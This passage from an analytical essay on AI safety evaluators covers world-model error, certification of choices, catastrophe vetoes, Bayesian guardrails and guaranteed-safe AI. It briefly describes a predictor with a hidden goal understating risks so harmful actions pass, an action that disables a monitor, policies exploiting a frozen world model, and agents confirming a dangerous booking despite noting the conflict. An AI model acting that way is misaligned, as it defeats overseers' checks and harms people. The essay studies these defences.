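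Their counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because every predictor ranks its three policies correctly. It effectively has two rooms with two buttons each, and one button in each room earns a point. The starting room is random. One policy always presses the right button, another always presses the wrong one, and the third presses the same button in both rooms, so it is right in only one. The policies come out in the correct order whatever a predictor assumes about movement between the rooms. That is the only reason the example has no imperfect predictor of the kind Skalse and colleagues found for scorers. For a finite list without ties, the 2ε argument also guarantees that a predictor will not reverse any pair if its value errors are below half the smallest gap between values.

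For large sets of policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues relax the definition. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has

V(π) − V(π′) > ε and V̂(π′) − V̂(π) > ε

so that reality and the model disagree by a clear margin on both sides. They then derive a *safe horizon* within which this cannot happen. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let *e* again be the largest error per step in the predicted probabilities. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon is at most

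H(ε, e) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/e)] / 2

If ε = 1, the most a single step can earn, an error of e = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below √(ε/e). Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires errors a hundred times smaller, as it does for full scoring with a fixed tolerance in points.

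The proof reverses the 2ε argument. If the model rates one policy more than ε better than another when it is actually more than ε worse, the errors in the two values add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma shows that neither error can be that large within the safe horizon. The guarantee holds however many policies an optimizer searches, but only if *e* limits the model's error in every situation, including untested ones.

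### When a reversal is cheap

Most of the reversals that the theorem shows to be unavoidable may be harmless. They arise in the proof from a very small step between neighboring policies, which have almost the same value. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two actions succeed with probabilities of 50 and 49 percent, but the predictor gives 50 and 51 percent. This error of two percentage points reverses the ranking, but acting on it lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point. In another of their examples, a predictor is always wrong about an irrelevant feature but still values every plan exactly. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the choice will change. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves acknowledge that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern.

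But the reply works only if the two policies are close in true value, which an evaluator can't check because it sees only the estimates. Suppose that two policies are truly worth 100 and 0, and that the model's estimates are 50 and 51. Choosing by the estimates loses 100 points of true value, yet the pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable for any ε of 1 or more, because the estimates differ by only 1 point. The relaxed definition rules out wrong rankings only when the estimated gap is large, so a wrong ranking with a small estimated gap can still lose a lot of true value. Within the safe horizon, regret is at most 2ε because every value error is at most ε, not because of the relaxed definition.

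Many small ranking errors can also add up to a large one. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies on each of their two tasks and trained them for 500 further steps against a frozen world model. One cheetah policy's true return fell from 329 to 150, while its score in the model rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. The loss averages 0.36 points per training step, so consecutive versions of the policy probably had similar true returns for most of the training. Over the 500 steps, the model's error for this policy grew from about 43 points to 223.

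This was an extreme case. The model's score and the true return moved in opposite directions for three of the ten cheetah policies and two of the ten walking ones. On average, predicted returns reflected some of the damage. On the walking task, they fell by 17.5 points, while true returns fell by 28.5. Still, using an evaluator to compare a fixed list of proposals is much safer than letting its approval steer a long sequence of small changes, which becomes riskier as more candidates are searched.

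### Certifying a single comparison

If no realistic predictor ranks everything correctly, an evaluator can still ask whether it is accurate enough for the choice in front of it. Dual-Frontier, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, compares a candidate with a reference, such as what the agent would otherwise do. It accepts the candidate only if

predicted advantage − bound on the predictor's error − bound on the sampling error > 0

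The predictor's error here is its error in the difference between the two options, so errors common to both cancel. Sampling error arises because the evaluator estimates the advantage from a limited number of simulated runs. A candidate that fails this test isn't necessarily bad. If it looks promising, the agent keeps to the reference and can gather more evidence about that comparison.

The method works only if the error bound is valid. In the drought example, suppose plan A is the reference and the utility assumes its predictor is off by at most 4 points on any difference between plans, ignoring sampling error. Plans B, C and D have predicted advantages over A of 11, 9 and 10 points, so all three pass. This is correct for B and C. For D, the predictor underestimates the risk of poisoning and is off by 90 points, so the certificate is invalid.

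Developers can use past cases in which they know the true advantage to set a bound that the predictor's error will exceed in at most, say, 5 percent of new cases of the same kind. Sampling error aside, at most 5 percent of all requests, including those in which the agent changes nothing, will then end in a harmful change. If the agent accepts 100 changes in 1,000 requests, 50 of those changes can be harmful without exceeding this limit. A disaster that occurs once in 10,000 requests can also fall within it.

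Another way is to test the predictor directly against the environment, which takes many trials when the options are close. Suppose that an action succeeds with probability either 0.5 + m or 0.5 − m, and that it is worth taking only in the first case. Telling the two cases apart takes a number of trials proportional to 1/m². To accept a good action 90 percent of the time and a bad one at most 5 percent of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 13 trials when m is 0.20 and 1,300 when it is 0.02. Zhu and colleagues calculated the required number for 13 values of m and found an exponent of 2.014, almost exactly the predicted 2. A mistake also does less harm when m is small, at least if all outcomes are of ordinary size.

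The same trial results can be used for many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues used 664 trials to test all eight combinations of situation and action in a small environment, then reused the results for 200 comparisons. Testing separately for each comparison would have taken 350,400 trials. Such reuse works only when the environment is small enough to test completely and doesn't change. In their control tasks, by contrast, Ariq and Ahmad could certify only 13 percent of choices on the cheetah task and none on the walking task with 64 real episodes per decision, although the model ranked most policies correctly.

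In simulated worlds with 16 situations and four actions, Zhu and colleagues compared their rule with accepting every predicted improvement. Over 11,520 requests, their rule reduced the share of harmful changes from 5.1 to 0.3 percent. When there was little evidence, the rule sometimes accepted no changes.

They then applied the rule to language-model agents that call software tools, on three public benchmarks. Qwen-AgentWorld, a world model for agents, proposed a revision of each tool call and predicted what it would change. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that two agents completed under different rules for accepting the revision.

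| When the agent accepts the revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Always | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| If repeated runs of the world model agree | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| If the predicted advantage is positive | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| If the predicted advantage exceeds both error bounds | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Accepting every revision did more harm than good. Simply comparing the two calls produced most of the improvement over accepting every revision, and the error bounds added another six or seven points. Both agents are small and fairly old, but with the full rule they did better than GPT-6 Astra alone, which averaged 84.6 percent. The comparison with the agreement rule somewhat favors Dual-Frontier, because Zhu and colleagues calibrated their bounds on a fifth of each benchmark's requests but gave the agreement rule a fixed threshold. The calibration and test requests also came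 from the same benchmarks, so the results don't show how well the bounds would hold for unfamiliar tasks.

### How much evidence a good choice needs

If only differences between candidates matter, a predictor should learn to choose good actions before its predictions become accurate. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports this pattern in a model that predicts how an action will change a company's database. For example, expediting one order may use up the stock that another order needs. The rules governing these effects differ between systems, and the model has to infer them from examples of past actions and their results.

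The researchers gave the model a varying number of examples from simulated systems it had not seen before, then had it rank 64 possible sequences of three actions. The regret below is a share of the range between the best and worst sequences. Prediction accuracy is an F1 score from a separate test. It reaches 1 only if the model predicts every change to the database exactly and adds no false ones.

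| Examples | Prediction accuracy | Rank correlation with true returns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.298 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.208 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.207 |

When the number of examples rose from 16 to 64, predictions became considerably more accurate and the overall ranking improved a little, but the chosen sequence was no better. A model that ignored all changes to the database and compared only the actions' costs had a regret of 0.393, so the predictions did help.

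This model needed only sixteen examples to achieve nearly all of its improvement, but its choices could still have been better. Ranking with the true simulator gave a regret of 0.107, about half the level at which the model stopped improving. Another 48 examples apparently didn't correct the errors that still led to bad choices. Choosing well can take less evidence than predicting in detail, so a developer who watches only prediction accuracy could easily believe that the choices are still getting better after they have stopped improving.

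### Whether the best candidate is acceptable

A ranking can be right even when the predictions are inaccurate, because it depends only on the order of the values, not their level. For the same reason, it can't show whether any candidate is good enough. If every plan were worth 1,000 points less, the order and the choice would be the same. Suppose the utility's list contained only plan D, worth about −80, and another plan worth −90. A perfect ranking would put D first, and the utility would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass poisoning because the alternative was worse.

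Including an option to do nothing helps, since any plan worse than inaction should then rank below it. But in a severe drought, inaction may be unacceptable too. Inaction is also the option least likely to share the predictor's errors about the other plans, which all intervene in the water system. To determine whether a plan is too dangerous, the evaluator has to estimate the plan's own risk and compare it with a limit, for instance by screening the candidates before ranking them.

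## Vetoing catastrophic actions

A veto sets a limit on each action's own risk. It rejects an action *a* if

P̂(catastrophe | a) > C

where P̂ is the predictor's estimate and C is a threshold that the developer chooses. Its *miss rate* is the share of catastrophic actions that it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it rejects.

### How much error a veto tolerates

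The estimate only has to fall on the same side of C as the true probability. In the drought example, with a threshold of 1 in 20,000, the predictor could underestimate plan D's risk of 1 in 1,000 by any factor below 20, and the veto would still reject the plan. The predictor could also overestimate a risk of 1 in 10 million by a factor of 500 without triggering a false alarm. Only risks close to C require precise estimates, and mistakes there do less harm, because an action slightly above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it.

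A developer who mainly wants to avoid misses can replace the estimate with an upper bound, a number known to be at least as high as the true probability. If the veto rejects every action whose upper bound exceeds C, no action with a risk above C gets through, though a looser bound causes more false alarms.

Upper bounds are often easier to find than estimates. To estimate the chance of a mass poisoning, a predictor has to model how a toxin gets into the water, how much of it the treatment plant removes, and how soon people notice. But nobody can be poisoned unless the toxin gets into the water, so the chance that it gets in is an upper bound on the chance of a mass poisoning. If that bound is below C, the predictor doesn't need to model the treatment plant or how soon people notice.

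Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives a biological example. Predicting exactly how a virus would affect someone might require simulating a whole body. But Ammann argues that we can show it can't infect people just by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. A veto based on this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

### Why the threshold must be low

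If each of *n* actions independently has a probability C of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − C)ⁿ. With C = 0.1, 25 actions give a chance of 93 percent. When n × C is small, the total risk is roughly n × C, so keeping it constant requires a veto threshold inversely proportional to the number of actions.

| Number of actions | Threshold that keeps the total risk within 1 percent |
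|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

These thresholds are set for the worst case, where every action is as risky as the veto allows. Most of an agent's actions, such as reading a file, are far safer. A developer could therefore give the agent a total risk budget and subtract the upper bound on each action's risk from it, which would leave room for a few riskier actions.

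When the veto threshold is low, the predictor's absolute error must be small, though its estimate of a tiny risk can still be wrong by a large factor. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing a predictor for use in vetoes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) recommend a safety margin. If the threshold is C and the estimate may be off by up to *d*, the veto should reject any action with an estimated risk above C − *d*. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters when C is 10 percent. When C is 0.1 percent, the same error leaves no room for a margin, because even an action with an estimated risk of zero could have a true risk five times the threshold.

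A fixed threshold also works badly when inaction is dangerous. Suppose that doing nothing in a severe drought has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe, and a rescue plan would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. A veto threshold of 1 in 20,000 would reject both the plan and doing nothing. LawZero's design instead compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does not, and rejects an action that would multiply the odds by a set factor or more. The rescue plan passes this test because it lowers the odds.

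A relative threshold also has weaknesses. With a factor of 2 on the odds, it lets an action raise a risk from 10 percent to about 18 percent. Ten actions that each nearly double the odds can raise them almost a thousandfold if the evaluator compares each action with the situation the previous one left. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also assume that withholding an output is the cautious choice, and they note that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

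### The most alarming plausible theory

An upper bound on the risk of harm is harder to find when nobody knows how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a committee of experts who each have a theory that fits the data. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the highest forecast of harm, whereas if it averages the forecasts, the majority can outweigh the expert who is right.

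With enough theories, however, some theory will predict disaster from any action. The method therefore ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible:

1. Give each theory a prior weight, its probability before any data.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation. Then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it.
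4. Calculate the action's probability of harm under each theory that remains, and reject the action if the highest of these exceeds C.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and an action's risk under them is 0.001, 0.002 and 0.5. The weighted average is about 0.006, so a veto based on it with C = 0.01 would allow the action, even though the chance of disaster is 50 percent if the third theory is true. With α = 0.005, the third theory is still considered, and the veto rejects the action.

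The smaller α is, the more theories remain and the safer the veto. Let *p* be the prior weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the developer accepts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(harm | history, action, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | history, action, theory) among the theories kept

This holds for every action at every step. The proof has to show that unlucky data seldom removes the true theory from the list. On average, 1 divided by the true theory's weight never increases. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. Such a stock has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that price. So there is at least a 95 percent chance that the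 true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of 1/1,024. If the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with 1/20,000 of the total weight can then block an action on its own.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the list is countable (finite, or infinite but possible to number), and that the weights are exact. It does not assume that observations are independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. For independent data, a simpler rule uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. That rule is safe after enough observations, but the proof does not establish how many are enough.

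The bound has an accepted chance δ of failing, and if it fails, the veto may pass any action. The total probability of harm over *n* actions can therefore be as high as δ + nC. With δ at 5 percent, this limit cannot fall below 5 percent, however low C is. Lowering it to 1 in a million would require δ below 1 in a million and, with 1,024 theories, α below about 1 in a billion.

Keeping unlikely theories also gives some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a monitoring system records harm. As long as the monitor works, both theories make the same predictions, so observations can't show which is right. An evaluator that kept only the second theory might approve an action that disables the monitor. If α is small enough, the evaluator will probably keep both. The veto can then block the first tampering attempt, provided the first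 theory counts tampering as harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list contains the features that are worth a point. An action's reward is the number of its features on the list, plus random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start.

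An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a limit of about 4 points, the game explodes and the episode ends. The actions with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. At each step, a guardrail removes the actions it rates as too risky, and the agent picks from the rest, favoring those with high expected rewards. If no actions remain, the episode ends.

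The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and threshold C. One guardrail, which had access to the hidden list, allowed almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1, because even correctly estimated risks add up over 25 steps. Another, which used the weighted average over all theories, prevented explosions when C was low but often allowed them when C was higher, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the first.

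The results for the most-alarming-theory rule depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even at the higher thresholds, so the agent seldom exploded and earned few points. This is because one plausible theory at the start is that all ten features earn points. Under that theory, an action with five features would earn 5 points on average and probably cause an explosion, although its real average is more likely to be 2 or 3 points. If the guardrail rejects every action at this stage, the episode ends before the agent can collect the evidence that would rule the theory out.

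With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the weighted average. But the theorem's guarantee holds only when α is at most 1/1,024, so it probably didn't cover the settings that let the agent earn a lot.

The researchers also found that when an agent acted at random, the bound for large α was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem promises. Yet for actions with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The bound mostly held for the less dangerous actions, so a developer should separately measure how often it is too low for dangerous ones.

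### Missing theories and excessive caution

The guarantee is lost if the true theory is not on the list. All the theories may then overlook the same hazard, so that even the most alarming one underestimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the weights then concentrate on the theories that predict the observations most accurately. This only partly solves the problem, because a theory can predict ordinary observations best and still be wrong about a catastrophe that the data don't contain.

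LawZero's newer design uses a longer list that is meant to include the true theory. It allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. But a longer list makes overcaution worse. LawZero's prior strongly favors short theories. If the prior halves with each additional bit, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Limiting the chance of failure to 5 percent would then require α below 4 × 10⁻³². Realistic theories are much longer. With α that small, the most-alarming-theory rule would have to include an enormous number of strange theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action.

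Bengio, Richardson and colleagues avoid this problem by training the predictor to approximate the weighted average over theories, with a safety margin for approximation errors. This should reject fewer harmless actions, but it gives up the protection against harm when the true theory has little weight. They acknowledge that their safety argument is relative to what the available data support, and that the data may not reveal a hazard.

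The 2024 paper lists overcaution as an open problem and suggests learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. Each time the mentor acts without causing harm, theories that predicted harm lose weight. This would help with routine actions, but probably less with kinds of action that no mentor has tried. A high false alarm rate may be acceptable if a person reviews each rejected action within minutes. Another open problem is computation, since finding all the theories above the cutoff is much harder than estimating an average.

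### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme that includes the Bayesian veto. An AI's output takes effect only after passing a check with three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the output meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. Where it can't predict something, such as what a person will do, it can give a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the output is safe for all of them.

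Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 90 percent over 10 steps but 37 percent over 100, so long plans again require a much smaller ε.

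They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker because a dangerous AI needs accurate predictions only for the plan it pursues, while a verifier needs them for every plan it might approve. Richens and colleagues' theorem also allows an agent to be very capable without knowing much about rare events.

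Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) mainly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove such things, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 proposal, answers that a bound can be true without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

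The central disagreement is whether such bounds can be both true and useful, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that they can. A true bound is always available, since no risk exceeds 100 percent, but the veto will block actions that people want to take unless their bounds are below C. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared one of the biology proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Replying to Ammann, he called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. That leaves out many of the ways an AI's actions could affect people.

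Ammann also suggests a way to reduce how far ahead the verifier must predict. An advanced AI controls a system, and a simpler backup controller can return it to safety from a known range of conditions. The verifier doesn't have to foresee a distant catastrophe. It only has to show that the system will still be within that range a step or two from now, and if it can't show this, the backup takes over. This works for a power grid with a reliable backup, but not for an irreversible action such as releasing a virus.

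Any such proof also depends on conditions that can change. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous car that has to notice when poor visibility or failing sensors invalidate the assumptions behind its approval. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. The guarantee holds only relative to that model, so monitoring can still reveal errors in the model, despite Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

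The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports this work with £59 million. Dalrymple started its programme, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical safety guarantees. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had dropped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

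ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page (2026) adds that the agency canceled a planned funding call for physical applications and put cybersecurity first. ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that the method fails. But a model of a computer program can be nearly exact, so success in cybersecurity would reveal little about whether useful bounds exist for physical or social harms. The programme is due to end in 2027.

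LawZero's 2026 paper is about whether the predictor is honest, because one with a hidden goal could understate risks so that harmful actions pass the veto. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score equally well in training, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were 1 in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million. They argue that both numbers are small, mainly because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, but they don't measure either one.

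The argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it leaves open how accurate the predictor would be. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes human misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor, and proposes experiments to test the assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models. In July 2026 LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components.

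### Screening before ranking

An evaluator can combine a veto with a ranking, since a veto alone doesn't choose among the actions that pass. It first removes every candidate whose risk may exceed C, then ranks the rest by their ordinary benefits and drawbacks. The exploding-bandit agent chose its actions in roughly this way.

The alternative is to include catastrophe in a single expected value, which makes the ranking very sensitive to small errors. If a catastrophe would subtract 1,000,000 points, an error of 1 in 100,000 in its probability shifts a plan's score by 10 points, the entire value of plan B in the drought example. Plan C is worth only 2 points more than plan B, so to rank C above B, the evaluator's errors in the two plans' probabilities of catastrophe could differ by no more than 2 in a million.

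Screening keeps these errors out of the ranking because the scores of the plans that pass exclude catastrophe. However, each of these plans may still have a catastrophe risk of up to C. The ranking therefore ignores an expected loss of up to C times the harm from a catastrophe, and the chosen plan can be worse than the best plan that passed by that amount.

| Threshold | Largest expected loss ignored, if a catastrophe costs 1,000,000 points |
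|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 points |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 points |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 point |

In the drought example, a poisoning counts as a loss of 100,000 points, so a plan that passes a threshold of 1 in 20,000 can still have an expected loss of up to 5 points that the ranking ignores. Suppose a fifth plan has a benefit of 15 points and a 1 in 25,000 risk of poisoning. It passes the screen and ranks first, although its expected value is 11 points and plan C's is 12. Choosing it loses the utility only 1 point of expected value. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the ignored loss could be as high as 100 points, and screening would hardly help.

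These limits hold only if the veto catches every dangerous action. It would miss plan D, for example, if the predictor put the plan's risk at 1 in 100,000. If dangerous actions tend to be the most profitable, as in the exploding bandit, the ranking will tend to select those the veto missed, and more so as the number of candidates grows.

Screening may also reject every candidate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. A water utility would likewise need an emergency plan that its engineers had checked in advance.

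## Arguments on whether catastrophes are easier to foresee than ordinary effects

To veto actions, an evaluator needs to forecast only the probability that each one causes a catastrophe. This may be easier than forecasting ordinary effects on people's welfare, because catastrophes are large and almost everyone agrees that they are bad. But catastrophes are also rare and often have new causes, which may make them harder to forecast. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the ability to recognize a catastrophe and the ability to predict one as the same.

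### Recognizing and foreseeing

Let K be the set of outcomes that count as catastrophes. Recognizing a catastrophe means telling whether a described outcome belongs to K, which is the scorer's job. Foreseeing one means estimating how likely an action is to lead to such an outcome, which is the predictor's job:

P(K | a) = Σ P(o | a), summed over the outcomes *o* in K

People can often recognize that an outcome would be harmful without foreseeing that a particular action will cause it. In 2014, officials in Flint, Michigan, switched the city to a cheaper water source. The new water corroded old pipes and carried lead into people's homes. The officials surely knew that lead is poisonous, but they approved the switch without the treatment that would have protected the pipes.

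Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested foresight separately from the ability to recognize harm, using small simulated systems of 10 or 20 interacting variables. The planner had an exact rule for which outcomes were unsafe. It used a learned predictor to simulate each candidate action for three steps, discarded those with unsafe predicted outcomes, and chose among the rest. Unsafe choices were still common. Some were avoidable, meaning that a planner with the system's true rules would not have made them. Compared with a planner that assumed actions had no effect, the best predictor removed 75 percent of avoidable unsafe choices with 10 variables but only 59 percent with 20. About 30 percent of random actions were unsafe in these systems, so predictors might do worse on rare harms.

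Language models also recognize harms less reliably from a full record of events than from a short summary. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 records of AI agents doing something risky. Given a short summary, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered, models called the action risky more than 98 percent of the time. Given the full record, they did so 78 percent of the time on average. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent, and the first figure may overstate the models' ability. Most of the models date from 2024. The full record also included the risky action itself, so even this harder test didn't require much foresight.

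Newer agents can fail even when they have all the facts. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites, for example to book an MRI scan for a patient whose pacemaker makes the scan dangerous. Many agents wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. This failure matters less for an evaluator, which doesn't carry out the action, but agents also had trouble combining facts from different places. When asked, they said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks if the crucial fact about the person was on the record in front of them, and in only 2 to 14 percent if they had read it several screens earlier. Developers should therefore give an evaluator the relevant facts together with the proposed action.

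A refusal doesn't prove that a model foresaw anything. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models often respond more to alarming wording than to likely consequences. Such a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process but help with a dangerous request that is mildly worded.

### The case for "easier"

Catastrophes may be easier to foresee than ordinary effects because they are coarse events. A mass poisoning belongs to K whether it harms 5,000 people or 50,000, so confusing the two causes no error in P(K | a). Only errors that move probability into or out of K matter. The forum commenter charbel raphael similarly argues that people can identify one variable, the probability of human extinction, and look for ways to lower it without modeling everything that might happen afterward.

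However, a coarse outcome can depend on fine details. If each person with a disease infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches ten people on average and dies out. If each infects 1.1 others, the outbreak can spread to more than a sixth of the population. A predictor that is off by 0.2 on this number could miss an epidemic. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke. The wind blows loose papers into a spill, which spreads the contamination. The robot would have to notice the papers to foresee this result, even though the result is easy to describe.

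Moral agreement might also make catastrophes easier to evaluate than ordinary effects. People who disagree about taxes or euthanasia agree that a mass poisoning would be terrible. To veto actions that would cause mass deaths, an evaluator therefore has to forecast only deaths, whereas scoring ordinary welfare would require it to forecast everything people value.

This agreement is weaker in some cases. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how it would happen, and could be negative. *Axiological Cluelessness* argues that we may not know whether the long-run future is good on balance, which weakens the case for spending money on preventing extinction rather than on some health charities. These doubts concern the total value of the far future, and a developer can avoid them by defining K in terms of deaths in the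 next few decades. Disagreement about gradual losses is harder to avoid. For example, if a society slowly gave up control over its institutions, some people would call that a catastrophe and others would call it progress. Even perfect agreement about K would simplify only the list of outcomes to forecast, because their causes can still be numerous and obscure.

Many routes to catastrophe involve a few recognizable steps. An attacker must obtain a pathogen before releasing it, and an agent must delete the backups to destroy a company's data permanently. A predictor that can detect such a step doesn't need to forecast what would follow. Losing the ability to reverse course is a particularly useful warning sign because it is common to many different disasters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's irreversible action early in a task limits which corrections are possible later.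 The harm from a mistake then includes everything that follows from it.

But irreversible steps are not always recognizable. In 1935, Australian scientists released thousands of young cane toads as pest control, to eat beetles in sugarcane fields. The toads spread across northern Australia, and nobody has been able to remove them. Many other irreversible steps are harmless. People can't undo burning fuel or sending most emails, so a veto on everything irreversible would stop ordinary work.

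Finally, caution can partly replace knowledge of consequences. *Metis AI* (2026), which discusses digital work with irreversible consequences, draws on two older arguments for caution. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping other options open has a value of its own, because new information may arrive. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 for giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic possibilities when consequences are irreversible.

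Suppose a water utility could store treated wastewater in an aquifer. Storage is equally likely to be worth 30 points or to contaminate the aquifer permanently, which would be worth −20. Acting now has an expected value of 5 points. Suppose also that a year's study would reveal which outcome to expect, and that the delay would subtract 2 points. The utility would then store the water only if the study showed it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 13 points. The utility can therefore tell that it should wait without knowing whether storage would contaminate the aquifer.

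This works only if the study is informative and waiting is safe. If the study revealed nothing, the utility would lose 2 points by waiting. Jonas's rule also gives little guidance when both action and inaction could end in catastrophe. Caution is therefore a good reason to think a veto can work with poor forecasts, but it doesn't make catastrophes easier to foresee.

### The case for "harder"

A predictor can learn about ordinary effects from records of millions of past loans, prescriptions or software updates, but there may be no past case of the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. Even after a long period without a catastrophe, the exact size of a small risk remains unknown.

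Knowledge of mechanisms can make up for some of this. In 1940, five years before the first nuclear explosion, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small amount of uranium-235 could make a very powerful bomb. Madapathi found a more modest benefit in a predictor that learned a separate mechanism for each variable. The test used actions that changed two variables at once, which had not appeared in training. In the 10-variable systems, 18 percent of the avoidable unsafe choices remained with this predictor, compared with 28 to 55 percent with predictors that lacked this structure. But the benefit appeared only when the predictor's variables were the system's real ones, and when it had to construct its own variables, it did worse than the others. Combining known mechanisms helps predict the effects of new combinations of familiar parts, but it helps much less when the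 model is missing an important part.

Long causal chains make matters worse. Suppose that a disaster requires *n* steps, each of which can happen only after the one before. Its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities:

P(K | a) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

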